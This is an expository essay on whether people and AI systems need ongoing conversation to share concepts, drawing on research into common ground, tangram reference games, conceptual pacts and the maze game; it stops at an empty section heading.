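# Does shared meaning between people and AI systems need continual conversation?

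## What it means for a person and an AI system to share a concept

Concept alignment means that two parties understand the world through matching categories and distinctions, not just that they use the same words. People align their concepts partly by talking, as they settle on names for things, check that the other person has followed, and clear up misunderstandings. Some researchers hold that AI systems must also do this, and keep doing it, for their concepts to match human ones.

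A person and an AI system can use the same word for different concepts. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, to find out whether people would notice its flaw. They hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, the classifier labelled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its answers, eight of them correct, and ten of the students trusted it to work in the real world. Once the students could also see which parts of each picture had produced the answer, only three did.

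Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, show finer mismatches. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on each of eleven expressions of probability, and compared the answers with pooled results from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, and gave almost the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". But they averaged about 51 for "possible", compared with about 37 for people. The human average combines different readings of the word, since some people take it to mean nearly zero and others nearly fifty.

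A concept here means a category plus the distinctions that determine what belongs in it. Being able to define a concept is weak evidence of having it, at least for a machine. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, had seven models define 32 concepts, from slant rhyme to the sunk cost fallacy, and judged 94% of the definitions correct. Models that had defined a concept correctly still misclassified examples of it a little over a quarter of the time, and they failed about 40% of the tasks that involved producing or editing an example. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so we can infer little about current systems from these error rates, but it is still worth testing whether a system can use the concepts it defines.

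People's concepts do not exactly match one another either. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,800 Americans questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Individuals repeated their own answer 88% of the time, but two people picked at random were about as likely to disagree as to agree. The team estimated from the answers that people hold at least ten to thirty different versions of even a common noun's meaning. Participants also overestimated how many others would agree with them.

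Kabbach and Herbelot (2021) argue in *Avoiding Conflict* that speakers' concepts may only need to be compatible, meaning that they do not clash in use, rather than similar. Their evidence comes from statistical models of word meaning built from different bodies of text, so it makes the idea plausible but does not show that human conversation works that way. It is fairer to expect an AI system's concepts to match a person's well enough for the task than to require a perfect match, which people do not achieve with each other.

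### Common ground, grounding and repair

Clark's *Common Ground* (2025) defines common ground as everything that a group of people know, believe, perceive or assume and also take one another to share. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow and then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men have the information, but her visit is not common ground between them because neither knows that the other has been told. It would have been common ground if she had written to them jointly.

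Common ground can be personal, based on experiences people have shared, or communal, based on membership of a group such as English speakers or paediatricians. Clark thinks chatbots are short of both kinds because they have no biography and a nuclear physicist, for example, cannot place one in a profession and so must wonder whether it will understand talk of leptons. The physicist can test this by mentioning leptons and reading the reply.

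In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) use "grounding" to mean, roughly, saying something and checking from the response whether it was understood. They analyse a recorded exchange in which a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and then she answers "no". Uttering the question was not enough to ask it, because on their account a contribution to a conversation has two phases: one person presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. If the listener hasn't understood, the speaker needs to know whether they didn't notice that anyone spoke, noticed but didn't hear properly, or heard the words but didn't grasp what the speaker meant.

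Speakers look for positive evidence that a listener has understood, usually an "uh huh", a next turn that fits, or continued attention, because silence alone does not show it. They stop looking when both speaker and listener believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". That criterion depends on the task. A listener who wants the gist of a story can leave many details unchecked, while one taking down a telephone number will often repeat it digit by digit.

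All this takes work, and Clark and Brennan argue that partners try to keep their combined effort low. They list eleven kinds of effort, which they call costs. The speaker has to formulate an utterance and produce it, and the addressee has to receive it and understand it. The other seven fall on both partners and come from starting an exchange, delay, poor timing, changing speakers, showing or pointing at things, making mistakes, and repairing them. How much effort each takes depends on the medium. In a study by Philip Cohen that they discuss, tutors explained how to assemble a pump. Over the telephone, they got the student to identify a part before saying what to do with it. At a keyboard, where changing speakers takes more effort, they put both steps into one turn. Clark and Brennan expected this to lead to more misunderstandings and more work to fix them.

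A chat window is much like that keyboard. Neither side can nod or look puzzled, and a single turn tends to contain a lot. Correcting a misunderstanding also takes the person more effort than producing the text takes the model, since the person has to read several paragraphs, find the problem and type a correction. If the 1991 account applies here too, people will often leave a doubtful reply unchallenged.

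Conversation researchers use "repair" to mean fixing a misunderstanding. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* divides repair into a source of trouble, an initiation (such as "what?" or "whose husband?") and a completion. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* counts 2,053 cases of a listener prompting a repair in 48.5 hours of recorded talk in several languages, or about one every 1.4 minutes.

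Symbol grounding concerns how words connect to perception and the world, which is a different matter from grounding in conversation. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the problem with a learner who knows no language and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which every unknown word leads to more unknown words. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) distinguishes the two senses but also points out a link between them. The same word may connect to the world differently for different speakers, because they have perceived and know different things, so they have to work out together what they are referring to.

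"Alignment" also has two meanings. In dialogue research, it means that speakers converge on linguistic choices as they talk. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) uses the word this way, as when someone whose partner says "coach" starts saying "coach" instead of "bus". In AI safety, it usually means value alignment, which is getting AI systems to act according to human values. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of that literature, treats value alignment as an iterative, two-way process between people and machines, which brings the two meanings closer. But two speakers can align in the dialogue sense by both saying "coach" and still have different vehicles in mind.

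### The argument for concept alignment

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that an AI system has to understand the world in terms of the concepts people use before anyone can align its values with theirs, because values depend on concepts. They say that work on AI alignment has skipped this step. In one of their examples, a young child sees the same amount of liquid poured into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, and believes that the tall glass holds more. If the liquid is juice, the child and an adult may both want fair shares but disagree about what a fair share is, because the child lacks the adult's concept of volume.

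A person and an AI system can use the same word without sharing a concept. Rane and colleagues illustrate the problem with a thought experiment from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word might mean a rabbit, a stage in a rabbit's life, or a rabbit's undetached parts, and everything the linguist can observe fits all three. People manage to communicate because they have similar bodies and similar experience of things like apples, so it does little harm if one pictures a red apple and the other a green one. They reduce the remaining differences by interacting, and sometimes form conceptual pacts, which are temporary agreements on how to think of a thing and what to call it. An AI system has less in common with a person to begin with, and Rane and colleagues conclude that human–AI alignment,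 too, "must be dynamic and adaptive".

The last step of the argument is the weakest, because the fact that people refine their concepts by talking does not show that a machine has to, or that talking is the only way. Rane and colleagues do not quite claim that it is the only way. They rely on images, sound and other sensory data for much of the training, and use interaction to fine-tune the result. Experiments can measure how similar a model's concepts become to human ones without any conversation. *Alignment Games* (2026) still puts more emphasis on interaction, describing conceptual alignment as a "runtime collaborative process", something people and systems do while they work together.

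One kind of interaction, reinforcement learning from human feedback, already shapes most chatbots. People rank a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards the sort they prefer. Rane and colleagues object that this works on behaviour, and that nobody knows whether it leads a model to form human-like concepts. Their worry is reasonable, because raters who saw only the wolf program's labels would have approved eight answers out of ten and so rewarded it for relying on snow. But their objection leaves open whether human feedback can produce matching concepts.

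### How the wrong concepts lead to the wrong values

The step from concepts to values has a mathematical form, which Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, worked out in a companion paper. Their setting is inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer watches someone act and infers the rewards that person is after. If ζ is the observed path and R a candidate set of rewards, the observer computes

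P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) · P(R),

and normally assumes that the person plans with a correct picture of how the world works, T. But people plan with simplified pictures, which the paper calls construals. An observer who allows for this infers the rewards and the person's own picture, T̃, together:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃).

In the paper's example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food place. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through buildings, and she does not realise they are unlocked. She goes to the fast-food place, and a naive observer concludes that she likes it better.

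An example with invented numbers shows the size of the error. Suppose the observer watches Alice in three towns. In the first, an open street leads to the bakery, and she goes there. In the other two, the only way to the bakery is through an unlocked building, and she buys fast food. She picks her favourite nine times in ten when she thinks she can reach both places, and otherwise goes to the only one she thinks she can reach.

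| What might be true of Alice | Probability of her three trips |
|---|---|
| Prefers bakery, knows about the doors | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Prefers fast food, knows about the doors | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Prefers bakery, does not know | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Prefers fast food, does not know | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

An observer who assumes that Alice knows about the doors compares only the first two rows. If that observer starts with no leaning either way, the chance that she prefers fast food is 0.081 / 0.090, or 90%. An observer who sees the same trips but starts with all four rows equally likely adds the two bakery rows and gets 0.909 / 1.09, or an 83% chance that she prefers the bakery.

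The paper also gives an upper bound on how much worse the first observer can do. The bound is γ · Rmax / (1 − γ)² multiplied by the largest difference between T and T̃, where Rmax is the largest reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how heavily future rewards count. The factor γ / (1 − γ)² is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so a conceptual error can cause a much larger loss over a long horizon. The typical loss may be much smaller than the bound.

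To show that the error occurs, Rane and colleagues simulated walkers in mazes modelled on Alice's town. In the hard case, the walker reached the preferred goal in one maze out of three. The observer that ignored construals confidently named the wrong goal, while the one that inferred both the construal and the goal got it right. Of 100 people who judged the same walks, 70% were right about the hard case, compared with 98% or 99% in the easier cases.

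The researchers had told their better observer exactly which feature of the maze a walker might overlook, and they acknowledge that real settings contain countless such features. Alice is also arguably missing a fact about some doors more than a concept. Still, the better observer works out her picture of the town without any conversation, by watching her walk. The mathematics does not require asking her about the doors, though asking would have been quicker.

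### How a language model is trained and used

A language model is a network of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. In the first stage of training, the model processes an enormous amount of text and predicts, at each point, the next word or piece of a word. An automatic procedure compares each prediction with the actual text and adjusts the weights to make the correct continuation more probable. Coelho Mollo and Millière explain that this captures something of meaning because words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar internal representations. Much of the text records people talking and writing to one another, so the model learns from human conversation without having taken part in it.

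Developers then train the model on human preferences. They also use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code that has to pass tests. The reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to correct answers. No person has to read, or be able to follow, the words the model produced while working on a problem.

The model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use. During a chat, it can also draw on its context window, the text available to it at one time, which includes the conversation so far. If a user explains that by "short" she means under a page, the explanation becomes part of that text and can shape later replies, but it does not change the weights. A new chat starts without the explanation unless the software saves it and adds it to the new context window, or the developer has since trained the model on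 the conversation.

### Three claims to test

The idea that shared meaning needs continual conversation therefore contains three claims, and evidence for one need not support the others.

1. **Conversation forms shared meaning.** As a claim of necessity, this fails if a system that has never exchanged a word with anyone turns out to draw the distinctions people draw. It could still hold for some concepts, such as what one user means by "short".
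2. **Conversation keeps shared meaning in place.** Here the match already exists, and the issue is whether it needs upkeep. Conventions, written records or periodic retraining might maintain it just as well.
3. **Meaning separates when conversation stops.** This is a prediction about what happens next, and testing it means measuring the match before and after the exchange ends.

If a person's concept and an AI system's still match after a long period without conversation, that counts against both the second and third claims. If they no longer match, that supports the third claim, but it supports the second only if nothing except conversation would have prevented the mismatch. The cause of the mismatch also matters. Fixed weights do not change on their own, so either further training has changed the model, useful context has dropped out of its context window, or the users have changed how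 they speak.

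## Tangram figures: how two people agree on a name

Much of what psychologists know about how two people settle on a name comes from the reference game, in which one player, the director, describes a picture so that another, the matcher, can pick it out. Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer published a version in 1964 and found that people shorten their name for an unfamiliar figure when they refer to it several times. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who starts with "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and shortens it to "martini" after three to six repetitions. The short name would have been useless at the start, so something must have happened during those repetitions to make it work.

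Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, seated two students at tables with an opaque screen between them. Each had the same twelve cards, each showing a black silhouette made from the seven pieces of the Chinese tangram puzzle. One student, the director, had the cards in a fixed order, and the other, the matcher, had to put theirs in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked. After each round the experimenters pointed out any mistakes and gave both players a new arrangement. Eight pairs each played six rounds, taking about 25 minutes.

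Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last, and their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. The pairs misplaced only 2% of the figures, so the shorter descriptions caused little confusion. Tangrams show this process clearly because they have no ordinary names. When Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs tried the game with pictures of common animals, many directors said "the zebra" or "the bear" the first time, because the pair already shared a name for the animal and didn't have to negotiate one.

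In the first round, each description was on average 4.6 words shorter than the one before it, perhaps just because directors had fewer cards left to rule out. In the sixth round the difference was only 0.4 words, although the cards ran out at the same rate. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs take this as a sign that directors were by then relying on names both players had accepted, whatever cards remained. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because descriptions that averaged eight words could not get much shorter.

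### From a description to a name

*Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) reproduces an exchange from these recordings that shows the steps. The director began by saying that the next figure "resembles someone that looks like they're trying to climb stairs", and that it had two feet, one way above the other. The matcher interrupted to ask about a slanted diamond on the right side. The director said yes, and the matcher said "got it". The director added that the diamond seemed to be off the back, and the matcher confirmed again. This took 54 words and six turns. Two rounds later, the director said "the person climbing the stairs" and the matcher said "okay", for a total of 11 words. By the sixth round they needed only four words, and the director said little more than "stair climber".

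The director started with a proposal, saying "someone that looks like" rather than "the stair climber", which would presuppose that the matcher sees a climber. Directors always described the figures in the first round. In later rounds, they used a definite phrase such as "the rabbit" to identify the figure in 89% of their opening remarks about it.

The matcher then amended the proposal by adding the diamond. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs call this an expansion, in which the director offers description x, the matcher adds y, and the pair accept x + y. The matcher can also replace the description. One director described a person carrying something that stuck out to the left, like an upside-down hat, and the matcher asked whether this was "the guy that's pointing to the left again". The director agreed, and used the matcher's description in the next round. Such replacements were rare, occurring for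 10% of the figures in the first round and none in the last, but they show that the matcher can supply the name as well as interpret it.

In the first round, pairs settled only 18% of the figures with the director's opening phrase and an "okay", and matchers asked for more description of 36%. By the sixth round, these shares were 84% and 3%.

Once a pair had accepted a description, they could shorten it, and they tended to drop the geometry and keep what the figure resembled. In the first round, directors described 42% of the figures by both resemblance and geometry. By the sixth, 77% of references relied on resemblance alone. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain that it takes less joint work to agree on one idea covering the whole figure than on a list of triangles and squares. The pair therefore kept a way of seeing the figure as well as a label for it. Hawkins and colleagues point out that automatic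 copying of each other's words would not by itself produce this result, because it could just as well leave both players repeating the same long description.

A pair could also identify a figure without agreeing on what it looked like. One director called a tangram "your monk and my machine-gun". Each player knew how the other saw the figure, and that was enough to find the card. Their concepts differed but were compatible in Kabbach and Herbelot's sense.

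### Why Brennan and Clark inferred a pact

In 1996, Susan Brennan and Clark published experiments with everyday objects, whose ordinary names make any departure from them easy to spot. A pair first talked about a shoe shown among other kinds of objects, and called it "the shoe". Then the experimenters put it among other shoes, and the pair had to say something like "the pennyloafer". When the experimenters brought back the original set, "the shoe" would again have been enough, but many directors kept saying "the pennyloafer". Similarly, people who had called a car "the sportscar" to distinguish it from a station wagon often kept the name when it was the only car in view.

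The history of the conversation affected which names people used. If they had chosen names only to be informative, they would have gone back to the shorter word. The objects did not determine the names either, since people in two different conversations had only about a 10% chance of using the same term for the same common object, while people within one conversation mostly kept to the same term.

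Brennan and Clark gave some directors a new matcher for the last phase, to test whether they reused a name only out of habit, because it was the word that came to mind first. Directors were more likely to keep the specific name with their original partner, and drifted back towards the ordinary name with a new one. If they had been acting only out of habit, they should have kept the specific name with the new partner too. Speakers also hedged more in early rounds than in later ones, with expressions such as "sort of", as one would expect if they were first proposing a way of looking at the object and waiting to see whether their partner accepted it.

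Brennan and Clark concluded that the two had made a conceptual pact about how to think of the object. For their shoes and cars, the choice of word is some evidence of the concept, because "pennyloafer" refers to a narrower category than "shoe". But Brennan and Clark inferred the agreement from how people talked, and didn't separately test how people sorted or remembered the objects. Memory could also explain the effect of the partner. A familiar face or voice may remind a speaker of the words that went with it, so the speaker would favour the old name with the old partner without keeping any record of an agreement.

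### When the director changes partners

Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark tested what directors assume a new partner knows. They recruited 96 students in groups of three. In each group, the director played six rounds of the tangram game with one matcher and then six with another. The experimenters varied where the second matcher spent the first six rounds, and assigned eight groups to each arrangement.

| Second matcher during the first six rounds | Director's words per figure, last round with first matcher | Director's words per figure, first round with second matcher | Seconds taken for that round |
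|---|---|---|---|
| Silent, beside the director | 8.8 | 15.4 | 70 |
| In another room, watching the director's cards and listening by video | 11.3 | 22.6 | 128 |
| In the same room, able to hear but not to see the cards | 9.8 | 45.5 | 217 |
| In another room, doing something unrelated | 8.2 | 30.4 | 196 |

With a new partner who knew nothing of the earlier rounds, directors went back to long descriptions, and the pair gradually shortened them again. The first round with the new partner took 196 seconds, about a third less than the 304 seconds the same directors had needed for their first round with the original matcher. They saved this time through practice or by using descriptions they already knew to work.

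A companion who sat silently at the director's table picked up most of the shared names. Conversation was needed to form the shared meaning, but a third person could acquire it by being present and seeing which figure each name went with, as long as the director knew they had seen this. Listeners who heard the names without seeing the figures got no such benefit. Directors used even more words with them than with complete newcomers, although the difference in time between the two groups was small enough to be chance.

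The video viewers had seen and heard the same things as the silent companions, and the directors knew it, yet the viewers' first round took nearly twice as long. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark think the directors were less sure of the viewers, because a director could see whether a companion was following and could treat them as a participant in the conversation. But people watching a monitor may also have paid less attention, and we cannot tell from the timings how much of the delay came from their uncertainty and how much from the director's. The video groups also came from a different university, though all four sets of directors had done about equally well with their first matchers.

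### What overhearers miss

In 1989, Michael Schober and Clark had people listen in on a director and matcher arranging tangrams and try to arrange the same figures from what they heard. The overhearers made more mistakes than the matchers, even when they had heard every word from the beginning. Those who started listening late did worse still, because they had missed the long descriptions that the short names came from.

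Unlike an overhearer, however attentive, a matcher who is unsure can hold up the game until the director says more. The director moves on as soon as the matcher is satisfied, so an overhearer who sees a different shape in the figure has to guess. The pair design their descriptions for each other, and the descriptions suit anyone else only by chance.

Overhearers are also slow to start using the names they hear. In *Priming and Conceptual Pacts in Overhearers' Adoption of Referring Expressions*, people adopted another speaker's names for objects when they were highly involved in the task, but merely hearing the names had very little effect. Whether the names were in common ground also made relatively little difference. These results support the idea that taking part matters, but they give less support to the idea that speakers carefully track what they share with whom.

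Like the overhearer, a language model that learns from records of other people's conversations cannot stop the speakers to ask what they mean. But it has far more conversations to learn from than a student listening to a single pair. Common names may appear in enough of them to make their meaning clear, but a nickname that two people invented for one odd shape probably will not.

### Whether listeners tie a name to its speaker

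If a pact belongs to particular partners, a listener should expect the person who made it to keep it more than someone who didn't make it. Researchers have tested this by tracking listeners' eyes as they follow spoken instructions. How soon a listener looks at the right object gives a moment-by-moment measure of understanding.

Dale Barr and Boaz Keysar reported in 2002 that listeners benefited from having heard an object's name before, no matter who had said it. In one of their experiments, 36 people heard instructions from a live speaker and from another speaker on a recording. They found an object about 1,500 milliseconds sooner if they had already heard a name for it. Having heard the name from the same speaker changed that benefit by only 50 milliseconds, which could easily be chance.

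Another of their experiments used names that begin alike. A speaker repeatedly called one picture "carnation" because it appeared next to another flower, and a second picture "sportscar" because it appeared next to another car. Later the carnation and the sportscar appeared together. When listeners then heard "car", they tended to look at the flower, as if they expected the speaker to say "carnation". They did this just as much with a new speaker, who could not have known about the earlier names.

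*When conceptual pacts are broken* (Metzing and Brennan, 2003) examined what happens when someone abandons an established name. Its 24 participants worked face to face with two assistants, who took turns in the room so that neither would know what the other had called things. An assistant then used either the established name for an unusual object or a new one that fitted it equally well. Listeners took about 286 milliseconds longer to find the object when the new name came from the assistant who had established the old one than when it came from the other assistant. When the speaker kept to the old name, it again made no difference who was speaking.

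The delay might mean that listeners associate each name with the speaker who used it. Or listeners might at first expect everyone to use the name they know, then correct themselves once they consider who is talking. Suppose Ann has been calling a figure "the blueprint" and Bob, who never heard her, calls it "the spaceship". On the second explanation, the listener will briefly look away from the figure because she already knows it as "the blueprint", then realise that Bob had no reason to use that name.

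Edmundo Kronmüller and Barr tested these two accounts in 2007 and found evidence for the correction account. From 300 milliseconds on, listeners were worse at finding an object when it was given a new name, no matter who was speaking. They did not do better with a speaker who had never used the old name until around 900 to 1,500 milliseconds. When they also had to keep a string of digits in mind, this improvement did not appear until after 2,400 milliseconds, which suggests that thinking about what a speaker knows takes effort.

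These listeners had heard only recordings, and Sarah Brown-Schmidt argued in 2009 that the lack of live interaction had hidden part of the effect. In her experiments, people who worked with a live partner found an object faster when that partner repeated a name they had agreed on than when someone else used it. New participants who heard edited recordings of the same sessions showed no such advantage. People seemed to associate the name with the partner only if they had taken part in the conversation, but William Horton and Daniel Slaten later found a same-speaker advantage with recordings too.

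To sort out these results, Kronmüller and Barr (2015), in *Referential precedents in spoken language comprehension*, went back to the data from ten experiments and analysed them together. They found three effects, which differed in timing:

- **An established name helps whoever says it.** This was the largest effect. It became reliable 400 milliseconds after the speaker began the name and lasted to the end of the period they analysed.
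- **It helps a little more when the same speaker repeats it.** This advantage appeared at once, peaked at 450 milliseconds and was no longer reliable by 700.
- **A new name causes less trouble when it comes from a different speaker.** This became reliable only at about 800 milliseconds.

They also calculated how much of the benefit depends on the partner. If X_same is the advantage of an old name over a new one when the speaker is the one who established the old name, and X_diff is the advantage when it is someone else, their index is

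2 · X_same / (X_same + X_diff) − 1.

The index is 0 if the speaker makes no difference, and 1 if an old name helps only when it comes from the original speaker. If an old name raised a listener's chance of looking at the right object by 31 percentage points with the original speaker and by 9 points with another, the index would be 2 × 31/(31 + 9) − 1, or 0.55. The average across the experiments was also 0.55. Roughly half the effect was therefore tied to the partner, and the rest came from the listener's memory of the names used earlier.

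So Barr and Keysar were wrong that the speaker makes no difference, but listeners do not tie names strictly to one partner either. The brief early advantage seems to come from memory, with a familiar voice prompting a familiar name. The later advantage fits better with listeners reasoning about what the speaker knows. Researchers still disagree about that reasoning, and Barr et al. (2025), in *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real time language comprehension*, describe the effect of common ground on real-time understanding as controversial. The evidence for partner-specific pacts is stronger in what speakers say than in the first half-second of listening, because directors clearly start again with a newcomer.

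### How pacts become conventions

If people start again with every new partner, it is not obvious how a community comes to share a language. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that people bring a "prior theory" of what words mean to a conversation, but understand each other through a "passing theory" they work out with the person in front of them. He concluded that "there is no such thing as a language". Yet, as Hawkins and colleagues point out, an English speaker can order an espresso from a stranger anywhere in the United States and expect roughly the same drink.

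Their mathematical model keeps both levels. A person has beliefs about what words mean to each partner k, written φₖ, and about what they mean in the community as a whole, written Θ. After observing how partner k uses and responds to words, Dₖ, the person updates both:

P(φₖ, Θ | Dₖ) ∝ P(Dₖ | φₖ) · P(φₖ | Θ) · P(Θ).

The first term on the right measures how well a particular set of meanings would explain what this partner did. The second measures how likely someone from that community is to have those meanings, and the third how plausible that picture of the community was to begin with. With a stranger, people can rely only on their beliefs about the community, but their observations of a familiar partner can outweigh those beliefs.

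The model also explains why first descriptions are long. Speakers weigh the chance that the listener picks the right object against the effort of saying more. In one simulation, a speaker could use either of two words for an object and thought it 55% likely that each meant that object to the listener. Using one word carries a 45% risk of pointing the listener to the wrong object. If the speaker uses both, the chance that both mislead is 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%. There is about a 30% chance that both are right and about a 50% chance that they contradict each other, which leaves the listener to guess. Because the model penalises a false belief much more heavily than a guess, the speaker starts by saying both words. Each success makes the speaker surer of both, until one is enough. Over 1,000 simulated pairs, the average length fell from about 1.5 words to about one.

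A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a pact can grow into a convention. A director has been calling a tangram "the skater" and wonders whether other people in the group would understand. If the name has caught on, 90% of them would know which figure it means. If it hasn't, 30% would still guess correctly from the shape. The director at first sees only a 20% chance that the name has caught on, so the chance that someone else in the group will understand it is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 42%.

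After a few successful rounds with one partner, the director is practically certain that this partner understands "the skater", but has learned much less about everyone else. The probability that the name has caught on rises to 0.2 × 0.9 / 0.42, or 43%, and the chance that the next stranger will understand it rises to 56%. If further partners understand it too, the director's beliefs change as follows.

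| Partners who have understood "the skater" | Probability that the name has caught on | Chance that the next stranger will understand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 42% |
| 1 | 43% | 56% |
| 2 | 69% | 72% |
| 3 | 87% | 82% |
| 4 | 95% | 87% |

A sensible director who has used the name with only one partner would still describe the figure at length to a newcomer, as the directors in the tangram experiment did. After the name has worked with four partners, it becomes reasonable to try "the skater" straight away. If the second partner had taken the name to mean some other figure, the chance that the next stranger would understand it would have dropped to 36%, but the director would have been just as sure of the first partner. A pact between two people can therefore survive growing evidence that nobody else shares it.

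People seem to generalise in this gradual way. In 2010, Nicolas Fay and colleagues had groups of eight play a drawing game, with each person playing repeated rounds with each of the other seven in turn. Players largely started afresh with their first few partners, but with later ones their opening drawings increasingly resembled those they had settled on before. The study had only four groups, so Hawkins and colleagues ran a larger experiment online, using words and tangrams, and found that names also carried over gradually to new partners.

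In the model, a convention is something a person can rely on without having talked to the listener before, as with "zebra" in the animal version of the tangram game. Such a convention still depends on conversation, but that conversation can have taken place earlier and with other people. A newcomer can't rely on earlier conversations elsewhere to understand a private nickname, and will need either an explanation or a chance to hear others use it.

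The model makes no clear prediction about what happens to a pact when two people stop talking. It represents forgetting by giving less weight to older rounds. With the setting Hawkins and colleagues used, a round ten rounds back counts for about 11% as much as the latest one. But this forgetting depends on how many rounds have followed, not on how much time has passed, so in the model two partners who part for a year would pick up exactly where they left off. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that explaining conventions over longer periods may require an account of long-term memory.

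## The maze game: copying each other or repairing misunderstandings

Two people can agree on a name for one tangram without agreeing on anything else, but to describe any position on a board, they need a shared scheme for what to count, where to start counting and what to call the parts. For *Saying what you mean in dialogue*, Garrod and Anderson (1987) built a computer maze game in which pairs had to find such a scheme. Psychologists have since used the game to debate whether people come to share these schemes mainly by copying each other or by sorting out misunderstandings.

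Two players sat in separate rooms and talked. Each had a screen showing a maze of small boxes joined by paths, and had to move a marker to a goal. The two mazes had the same shape, but neither player could see the other's marker or goal. Gates blocked some of the paths, in different places for each player. To change the gates on their own screen, a player had to get their partner to step on a switch that only the first player could see. This opened all the first player's closed gates and closed all the open ones. The players therefore had to keep telling each other where they were.

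Garrod and Anderson recorded 56 games between pairs of Glasgow students and collected 1,396 descriptions of locations. They sorted these into four types, which the table illustrates with descriptions of the same box.

| Type | How it works | Example | Share of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | Start at a landmark and follow the paths | "See the bottom right, go two along and two up" | 36.8% |
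| Grid | Give a row and a column | "I'm on the third row and fourth column" | 23.4% |
| Line | Choose a line, then a place on it | "Third bottom line, third box from the right" | 22.5% |
| Figural | Choose a shape, then a part of it | In the "top left-hand corner" of "the rectangle at the bottom right" | 17.3% |

Each type goes with a different way of picturing the maze. One pair who thought in paths had trouble describing the position of a box just above a corner, because the only path between them was a long detour. They worked their way up with "there's a box and then there's a gap" when they could have said that the box was two above the corner. For them, "up" meant a move along a path, and no path led straight up from the corner.

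Partners increasingly used the same type of description. Garrod and Anderson compared the first and second games of 20 pairs. Both players relied mainly on the same type in 10 pairs in the first game and in 19 pairs in the second. About six pairs would have matched by chance. Players also moved towards more abstract schemes. The share who relied mainly on shapes fell from 25% to 5%, while the share who relied mainly on a grid rose from 11% to 31%.

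Players seldom arrived at a shared way of describing the maze by discussing it. They talked about what a term meant or how to picture the maze in only 15 of the 56 games, and in nine of those they had finished an earlier game. Even when they agreed on a scheme, it matched just 59% of their later descriptions in that game.

### The same words for different schemes

*Toward a Mechanistic Psychology of Dialogue* (Pickering and Garrod, 2004) reproduces an exchange between two players, A and B. A was in the box second from the left and second from the bottom, and called it "two along", counting boxes. B was counting the links between boxes, so B took "two along" to mean the third box and described A's position as "one along" and "one up". A replied "uh-huh" and "yeah". About thirty turns later, B repeated this description, and this time A objected: "I'm not in the first box, I'm in the second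 box". After A explained how to count, B could see where A was.

Clark and Brennan say speakers look for evidence of understanding like A's "yeah", but here it was misleading. The mismatch was fairly easy to discover, though, because the two ways of counting give different answers for almost every box.

Garrod and Anderson point out that a mismatch can be harder to find when players use a code. Suppose two players label the columns of a five-by-five grid with letters and the rows with numbers. They can start the letters from the left or the right, and the numbers from the top or the bottom, which gives four possible schemes. The middle box is "C 3" in all of them, but "B 2" means a different box in each. If the players start only their letters from opposite sides, they will agree about the five boxes in column C and misunderstand each other about the other twenty. If they also start their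 numbers from opposite ends, they will agree only about the middle box.

People assume they share a scheme as long as they can make sense of what they hear, so these players might succeed several times before either noticed a problem. A few successes show only that the two schemes agree on those cases. To find out whether they agree elsewhere, someone has to bring up a case where the schemes might differ.

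Pairs also gave ordinary words narrower meanings. Some used "row" for horizontal lines of boxes, and others used it for vertical ones. Pairs who numbered rows like the floors of a building, as in "the second row", tended to avoid "the bottom row". They said "the first row" or "the bottom line" instead, reserving "row" for numbered lines. The players had never stated this rule, and a newcomer could not have found it in an English dictionary.

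### Changing partners

*Conversation, co-ordination and convention* (Garrod and Doherty, 1994) compared isolated pairs, who always played with the same partner, to a small community whose members changed partners after every game. According to *Semantic negotiation in dialogue* (Mills and Healey, 2008), the isolated pairs were better coordinated at first. By the later games, the community had converged on a single grid scheme, and its members matched each other's descriptions more consistently than the isolated pairs did.

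This is surprising if people align by getting used to one another, because the isolated pairs had far more time to do that. Mills and Healey think the variety of partners helped. A player who keeps meeting people with different habits runs into misunderstandings that two long-standing partners never have, and has to deal with them. The result also fits Hawkins and colleagues' account of how pacts become conventions, in which a name that works with several partners becomes worth trying with the next.

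### Copying first, repair second

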